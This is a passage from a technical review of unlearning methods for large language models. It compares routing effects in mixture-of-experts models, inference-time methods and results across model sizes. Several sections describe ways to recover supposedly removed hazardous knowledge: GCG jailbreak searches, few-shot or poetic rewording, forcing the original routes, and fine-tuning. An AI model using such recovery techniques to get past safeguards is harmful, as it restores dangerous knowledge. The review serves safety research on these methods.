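The two studies' broad conclusions are compatible, because the May study covers one model family and the September study concludes only that a pattern does not carry over to other families. Their results for LLaVA conflict, however. With GA, the 13B model kept 67% of its retain-set score in the September study, while the 7B model kept 100%. In the May study, the 13B model kept 71% and the 7B model kept 62%. The 13B model also forgot more than the 7B model in September but less in May.

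The published settings do not explain this. Both studies used a learning rate of 0.00002 for GA. The September researchers trained on one example at a time, which gives about 835 updates for five people. The May researchers used batches of 64 for five epochs, or about 40 updates for four people. Yet GA made the 7B model forget 1% of the target answers in September and about 70% in May. Other parts of the setup, such as the data or the LoRA settings, must matter. For the same method on the same model, the gap between studies was larger than the gap between 7B and 13B in either study.

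### Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes

In a *dense* model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small *router* in each layer sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters are active at a time. It needs about as much memory as a 30B dense model, but its computation per token is closer to that of a 3B model. A chart of unlearning results against model size could reasonably place it at either 3B or 30B.

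Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, tested GA, GradDiff, NPO and RMU on two such models, Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3B total, 2.7B active) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They compared the results with those for two dense models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and tuned the settings for each combination. On the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the mixture models generally lost much more general ability than the dense ones. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, later ran three of the methods on the same two mixture models. These are the results for Qwen1.5-MoE, where guessing would score 0.25 on both tests:

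| Method | Zhuang and colleagues: WMDP cybersecurity | Zhuang and colleagues: MMLU | Xie and colleagues: WMDP cybersecurity | Xie and colleagues: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.419 | 0.598 | 0.424 | 0.595 |
| GA | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.296 | 0.322 |
| GradDiff | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.266 | 0.230 |
| NPO | 0.345 | 0.461 | 0.269 | 0.248 |

GA's results are nearly the same in both studies. In the first study, NPO appears to do the least damage to the model's other abilities, but it also removed the least target information. In the second, it removed almost all of the target information, and MMLU accuracy fell to about chance.

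### Changing the route instead of the knowledge

For an input $x$, the output of a mixture-of-experts layer is

$$y=\sum_{j\in S(x)} g_j(x)\,f_j(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of experts that the router selects, $f_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$ and $g_j(x)$ is its weight. Unlearning can therefore reduce the probability of an answer in two ways. It can change what an expert computes, or it can change which experts the router selects.

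Suppose the router sends each token to the highest-scoring expert and, for a question about malware, scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9. Lowering A's score by 0.2 sends the question to B, which never stored the answer. The model stops answering, but A still holds the information. Harmless questions that relied on A may now go to B as well, which reduces general ability. Later unlearning steps then damage B, even though it never held the target knowledge.

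Zhuang and colleagues found direct evidence that this can happen. When they used GA to train only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE, its score on the hazardous questions fell to 0.253, about the level of guessing, even though the experts were unchanged. MMLU fell to 0.298. MMLU still fell to 0.324 when they froze the routers and trained only the experts. Frozen routers can still select different experts because their selections depend on activations, which shift when experts in earlier layers change.

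*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unlearning changed the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B selects. For each retain-set input, it divided the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning by the number selected at either time. On WMDP, the average was 0.21 for GradDiff, 0.43 for RMU and 0.45 for NPO. With eight experts per token, 0.21 means that about five of the eight had changed, and 0.45 means about three. MMLU scores fell from about 0.70 to 0.32 with GradDiff, 0.35 with RMU and 0.48 with NPO.

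In their most informative experiment, they repaired the routers after unlearning by adjusting each one to give retain-set text its original scores again, without changing the experts. After RMU, the repair raised MMLU from 0.35 to 0.66, so altered routing had caused most of the damage. NPO had the highest MMLU score before the repair, but RMU led afterwards, with 0.66 against 0.59.

It is less certain that the hazardous knowledge also survives in the experts. Zhu and colleagues took questions whose routing had changed and forced the unlearned model to use the original experts. Accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.37, which they interpret as evidence that the new routing had hidden the knowledge. But adding five worked examples to the prompt, or rewriting the question as a poem, raised accuracy by about the same amount without changing the routers. When they repaired the routers after RMU, accuracy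 on the hazardous questions rose only from 0.26 to 0.28. The repair used retain-set text, so it may not have restored the original routes for those questions.

### Experts that the retain set does not protect

Xie and colleagues describe a second problem, which does not require any change in routing. Under GradDiff, the gradient for expert $j$ is

$$-p_j^f\,\bar g_j^f+\lambda\,p_j^r\,\bar g_j^r$$

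Here $p_j^f$ and $p_j^r$ are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that reach the expert, and $\bar g_j^f$ and $\bar g_j^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. If 20% of forget-set tokens but only 2% of retain-set tokens reach an expert, the forget gradient has ten times the weight of the retain gradient when $\lambda$ is 1. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 would balance the weights for this expert but hold back forgetting in others where the retain gradient already has enough weight.

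When Xie and colleagues applied GradDiff only to the experts that the forget set activated unusually often, MMLU on Qwen1.5-MoE was 0.573 instead of 0.230, with about the same forgetting. Giving more weight to retain-set tokens that reached those experts raised MMLU to 0.582. Ordinary GradDiff did about as well as these two changes combined when its retain set came from biology and cybersecurity instead of general Wikipedia text. Part of the apparent weakness of mixture-of-experts models therefore comes from the choice of retain set.

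Researchers disagree about how many experts to change. Zhuang and colleagues got the best results by training a single expert and adding a penalty that keeps the router selecting it. Zhu and colleagues found that this left more recoverable knowledge than training all the experts while restricting changes to the routers.

The standard methods do not always ruin these models. Xie and colleagues also tested removing the Harry Potter books in MUSE from Qwen3-30B-A3B. NPO's selectivity was 0.26, GradDiff's was 0.12 and GA's was −0.02. The methods ranked in the same order on the dense 7B model in the original MUSE experiments, although the order of three methods can easily match by chance. The starting points also differed, because the dense model had extra training on the books, while Qwen3 knew them only from its original training.

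## What is known about models above thirteen billion parameters?

Researchers have tested unlearning on models with up to 236 billion parameters, but most of those tests cover only one or two methods. The weight-changing methods with results at 32B to 47B mostly worked about as well there as at 7B, and one of them also has results at 70B. Above 70B, the tests use methods that change the model's input or output rather than its weights. Very few studies compare the same methods on both small and large models, so there is little direct evidence on whether the methods' ranking changes with size.

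### RMU at 34B and 47B

Li and colleagues ran RMU on Yi-34B-Chat and on Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion total parameters. The table shows their results on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU. Guessing scores 25% on both tests, so selectivity in this section is based only on the points above 25.

| Model | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Selectivity |
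|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 0.81 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 0.79 |

RMU worked about equally well on all three models. The Mixtral result shows that RMU does not always ruin mixture-of-experts models, although it halved the MMLU score of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the GRIP experiments.

These results do not show how RMU ranks against other methods on larger models. On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues compared it with three earlier methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD, and RMU clearly outperformed them. They did not run the earlier methods on Yi or Mixtral because those methods had performed poorly at 7B. That saved computing time, but it relies on the assumption that a method that fails at 7B will also fail at 34B.

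Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge remained after unlearning. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, whatever the model's size. They then attacked Yi-34B with GCG, an algorithm that searches for text to add to a prompt so that the model complies. The original model gave the hazardous answers within 50 search steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. This suggests that unlearning at 34B was not especially shallow, but the attack covered only two questions.

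### Concept erasure at 32B and 70B

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, tested a weight-changing method called ELM on Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B. ELM uses the model's own sense of what an expert would write. For each passage about bioweapons, the researchers compute the next-word probabilities three times: with no introduction, with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert ($c_-$), and with one that presents the writer as a novice ($c_+$). The model then trains towards

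$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x|c_+)}{P(x|c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.4 without an introduction, 0.5 for the expert and 0.1 for the novice. With $\eta$ at 1, its target is 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.08, before rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The researchers train LoRA matrices in the early layers to match these targets, and a second loss holds the model to its original predictions on other text.

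They compared ELM with RMU and RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, but only on models of 7B and 8B. These are the selectivities for biology:

| Model | ELM | RMU | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 | not tested | not tested |

The methods rank in a different order on each of the three smaller models, so the lack of results for other methods at 32B matters. ELM did about as well on Qwen2.5-32B as on Zephyr-7B. RMU matched ELM on Zephyr-7B but did badly on Llama-3-8B, and it might do as badly on Qwen2.5-32B. On Llama-3-70B, ELM lowered the biology score from 82.4 to 32.1 and the cybersecurity score from 54.8 to 28.0, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.6 to 7.2. No other method was tested at that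 size either.

Gandikota and colleagues found that the best recipe changes with model size. Smaller models sometimes wrote incoherent text about the erased topic, so the researchers added a third loss that trains the model on fluent replacement text. At 32B and 70B this loss was unnecessary. Without it, Llama-3-70B scored 32.1 instead of 33.7 on biology, where lower is better, and 75.7 instead of 75.2 on MMLU. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at telling expert text from novice text, which makes the training targets more precise. The differences are small, but a developer who copied the full small-model recipe would train with an extra loss for no benefit.

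### A ranking at 34B that depends on one number

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, compared two weight-changing methods, RMU and their own UUE, on Yi-34B-Chat. UUE leaves the original weights alone and inserts a new matrix after the feed-forward part of selected layers, changing that matrix only in directions that the retain-set activations hardly use. UUE did better in their tests, lowering the biology score from 75.3 to 45.2, while RMU lowered it to 51.2.

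Li and colleagues, however, reported a biology score of 30.7 for RMU on the same model, which would put RMU well ahead. The other five numbers for the original model and RMU are identical in the two papers. The sixth could be an error or come from a separate run. Another group, whose work on prompts is discussed below, got 31.0 for RMU on Yi-34B. If RMU's biology score is about 31, its selectivity would be 0.84, compared with 0.56 for UUE. The claim that UUE beats RMU at 34B therefore depends on one number that two other papers contradict.

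### Four methods on three sizes of Qwen

Broader comparisons exist at around 32B. In the TRIAGE study, seven of eight methods failed to lower Qwen3-32B's biology score, possibly because the settings did not suit the model. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tested GradDiff, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on Qwen2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 32B, with three random seeds each.

Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts about 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity. In each pair, one text shows a harmful use of the concept and the other a benign use. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both, then tried to remove only the harmful uses. Their main measure is how helpful the model is on benign questions minus how harmful it is on harmful ones. On this measure, every method fell well short of a model trained only on the benign texts, and the results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

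A larger model did little to improve GradDiff's scores. The first three result columns are based on the models' answers to questions, and the last is based on their continuations of the original texts. The scores are shares with no correction for chance, because chance scores are not an issue here.

| Model | F | R | Selectivity, questions | Selectivity, continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.82 | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
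| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

GradDiff destroyed the benign knowledge along with the harmful knowledge at every size. On questions, selectivity rose slightly as the models grew, but on continuations it fell. GradDiff also lowered scores on the benign questions below their level before fine-tuning on the benchmark's texts. The 32B model scored 0.39 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after unlearning, while the 3B model scored 0.18 and 0.09.

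### Adding noise to the prompt

The widest test of an inference-time method comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, whose method is called ECO. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier, based on RoBERTa or a 1B Llama model, reads the user's prompt and estimates the probability that it concerns the forgotten material.
2. If the probability is below a threshold, the prompt goes to the large model unchanged. The researchers choose the threshold on separate data to keep both kinds of mistake rare.
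3. If it is above the threshold, the system converts the prompt to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, and adds noise to the first number in each list.
4. The large model answers the corrupted prompt. Since it can no longer make out the question properly, it answers as if it did not know.

The only thing left to learn is the strength of the noise, $\sigma$. The researchers define $d(\sigma)$ as the gap between the model's scores and those they would expect from a retrained model, which for multiple-choice questions means 25%. They measure the gap at slightly higher and slightly lower strengths and move $\sigma$ in the better direction:

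$$\sigma_{k+1}=\sigma_k-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

This needs no gradients from the large model. For WMDP, they tuned $\sigma$ once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, and used the same value on 100 models from 0.5B to 236B.

The table gives selectivity for WMDP biology on five of them. "Prompting" means instructing the model not to answer such questions correctly. Values above 1 mean the biology score ended below chance.

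| Model | Total parameters | Prompting | RMU | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7B | −0.01 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 34B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141B | 0.32 | not tested | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 236B | 0.36 | not tested | 1.03 |

The three methods rank in the same order at 7B, 34B and 47B, which is some evidence that the ranking is stable. Prompting worked much better above 7B, probably because it depends on how well a model follows instructions. But it also lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by almost 12 points.

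ECO's near-perfect scores reflect its classifier more than the large models. MMLU scores stayed exactly the same on all five models because questions the classifier doesn't flag go to the original model. The classifier is the same whether the model has 7 billion parameters or 236 billion, so there is little reason for ECO to get worse with size. Its weakness is that the original model fully answers any prompt the classifier misses.

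Liu and colleagues also fault RMU for not removing the models' chemistry knowledge. On Yi-34B, the chemistry score was 54.7 after RMU and 24.0 with ECO. But Li and colleagues chose not to use RMU to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

### Correcting a large model with two small ones

UCD, the contrastive-decoding method of Suriyakumar and colleagues, changes the output instead. One small model trains on the forget set ($A_f$) and another on the retain set ($A_r$). Whenever the large model $P$ predicts a word, the system subtracts the difference between the two:

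$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y|x)=\log P(y|x)-\alpha\,\big[\log A_f(y|x)-\log A_r(y|x)\big]$$

Suppose the large model gives a forgotten author's birthplace a probability of 0.6, while the two small models give it 0.5 and 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 1, the new value before rescaling is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.06. On other topics the two small models mostly agree, so the correction is close to zero.

This would reproduce retraining exactly under one condition. Let $P_r$ be the large model retrained without the forget set, and suppose the gap between the small models is always $m$ times the gap between $P$ and $P_r$. Setting $\alpha = 1/m$ then gives

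$$\log P-\frac{1}{m}\cdot m\,(\log P-\log P_r)=\log P_r$$

In practice the condition holds only roughly, and nothing guarantees that a 13B model's gaps resemble those of a 70B model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-70B with 13B helpers, using TOFU's 10% forget set. Forgetting came close to that of the retrained model, and utility was about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model. NPO and GradDiff, two competing unlearning methods, ran out of memory, so they could not be compared.

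It is strange that UCD beat the retrained model by 17 points. The researchers credit contrastive decoding, which other studies have found to improve text quality, but the baseline may also be weak. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B had a utility of 0.58 when retrained without 1% of the authors and 0.56 without 5%. A retrained 70B model should not do worse than that, so its fine-tuning may have gone badly. In that case, UCD's 62% would be an ordinary result, close to the 7B model's score before any unlearning.

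The comparison at 13B is more useful because it includes GA, GradDiff and two forms of NPO. On MUSE's news articles, UCD with 7B helpers scored 36.4 on forget-set questions and 43.9 on retain-set questions, close to the retrained model's 38.1 and 46.2. GA and GradDiff scored zero on both sets, and NPO with retain-set training scored 28.8 and 34.3.

### How small can the helpers be?

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use the same correction and add a version that bans the $k$ words on which the two helpers differ most. Using larger helpers improved the results noticeably on MUSE (from 1.3B to 2.7B) but made less difference on TOFU (from 1B to 3B).

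Even trigram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the previous two and take almost no compute to run, worked surprisingly well as helpers on some MUSE tests. They did so mainly where the question resembled the original text, and they failed almost completely on TOFU. A very simple helper can therefore stop a model from reciting a text, but not from answering questions about it.

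If the large model has $N$ parameters and each of its two helpers has $n$, running the helpers increases computation by a fraction of about $2n/N$. Two 13B helpers add 37% to the computation of a 70B model, while two 1B helpers add 3%. Merchant and Levy measured more than 1,200 combinations, with main models from 300M to 80B, and found increases close to this formula. Those measurements don't cover how well the models forgot.

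The helpers do not have to come from the large model's family. Merchant and Levy mapped the vocabularies of small OLMo, Gemma and Qwen models onto the main model's, and the results stayed close to those with same-family helpers. This matters for large models that have no small models in their family.

They also trained the main model to imitate its own corrected output, which moves the unlearning into the weights. The resulting model beat earlier weight-changing methods on TOFU and on MUSE's knowledge questions. It leaked no more than a retrained model when the researchers sampled many answers to each TOFU question. But this step requires training the large model, so the memory problem at 70B returns.

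### Four agents that edit the answer

*Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning* (Sanyal and Mandal, 2025) presents ALU, a system that needs only a list of forbidden names and the ability to send prompts to a model. ALU runs four prompted models in sequence. The first answers the question normally. The second looks for direct or indirect references to anything on the list and writes five cleaned-up versions of the answer. The third, always GPT-4o, scores each version from 1 to 5 for secrecy and usefulness. The fourth combines the best versions, or refuses to answer if their average score is too low.

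Sanyal and Mandal ran ALU on 31 models, including GPT-4o and models with 2B to 72B parameters. On three of these models, they used questions about Harry Potter characters to compare ALU with two other inference-time methods: ICUL, which adds examples to the prompt, and Guardrail, which has a second model filter the answers. Higher scores mean less information leaked.

| Model | ICUL | Guardrail | ALU |
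|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 8.1 | 9.5 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three models, and the ranking barely changed with indirect questions, jailbreaks and other languages. ALU's lead over Guardrail shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4 on the strongest model, so the choice between them matters less there. However, the test favours ALU, because GPT-4o is one of ALU's four agents even when the main model is small, and GPT-4o also graded the answers.

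The comparison with weight-changing methods on WMDP is harder to trust. Sanyal and Mandal label the model Llama-3-8B, but their scores for the original model and three unlearning methods are all within half a point of the scores Liu and colleagues published for Zephyr-7B. The method names also differ in two rows, where Sanyal and Mandal's scores for SCRUB match Liu and colleagues' scores for LLMU, and their scores for SSD match Liu and colleagues' scores for SCRUB.

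### A win may only show which methods could run

Studies compare fewer unlearning methods on larger models. This table shows the most methods each study ran on a single model, using WMDP or, for Kale and Harris, their own benchmark.

| Study | 7B to 8B | 32B to 47B | 70B or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 2 | 0 |
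| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Kale and Harris | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Researchers leave some methods out of tests on large models because of cost, limited access, or poor results on a small model. For example, any ranking of methods on GPT-4o by outside researchers includes only those that work through prompts and answers. Li and colleagues left out methods that had performed poorly on a small model.

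All three reasons distort the ranking of methods at the largest model sizes. If five methods are equally likely to be the best at 70B and a study can run only two, it has a 40% chance of including the best one. The better of those two may still be a good choice for a developer with the same budget, who couldn't use a method that doesn't fit on the available hardware. But a company with more servers could run the other three, which the study didn't test.

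The winners at each size also don't show that larger models respond better to inference-time methods. Weight-changing methods win many comparisons at 7B, and inference-time methods win nearly all of those above 70B. But in Liu and colleagues' results, ECO already beats RMU at 7B, and its lead is no larger at 34B. The comparison changes above 47B because RMU is missing.

### Does hiding knowledge count as unlearning?

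Inference-time methods do best in these comparisons partly because the benchmarks test only a model's outputs. Whether that test is fair depends on how one defines unlearning.

Liu and colleagues defend a standard they call weak unlearning, which requires the system's outputs to match those of a retrained model. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell the difference, so for that user the information is gone. Merchant and Levy go further and argue that changing the weights is often unnecessary and does more harm to the model. They consider methods that leave the weights unchanged suitable for uses such as right-to-be-forgotten requests, which are too frequent and unpredictable for a developer to retrain for each one.

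TOFU took the opposite view of that use, since the personal data is still in the weights. Kale and Harris likewise think unlearning should remove harmful knowledge rather than suppress it. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed an inference-time method but warn against presenting it as permanent deletion.

The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to many methods that change the weights. Rounding the weights to four bits or training the model further can bring back much of what those methods appeared to remove. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it erases it. Removing the matrices that UUE adds restores the original model exactly. The methods differ mainly in how much work it takes to recover the information, which depends on who has the weights.

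When a company hosts the model, users can't remove the classifier or the helpers, so they have to find a prompt that gets past them. The company can update its defences when someone does. It can also keep the original model available to approved users, such as biosecurity researchers, without storing a second version. The remaining risks are jailbreaks, theft of the weights, and customers who fine-tune the model through the company's service. Li and colleagues point out that a company can counter the last risk by applying unlearning again just before it deploys the fine-tuned model.

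Once a company releases a model's weights, inference-time methods offer no protection, because anyone can run the model without the classifier. Only changing the weights can help. A developer who trains that change as a separate add-on, as with UUE or LoRA, must merge it into the model before release. Even then, users can fine-tune the model on the missing material, and Li and colleagues say their approach does not solve this problem for open models. The relevant test for a released 70B model is therefore how much hazardous knowledge returns after fine-tuning. This test excludes ECO, UCD and ALU, which work only at inference time.
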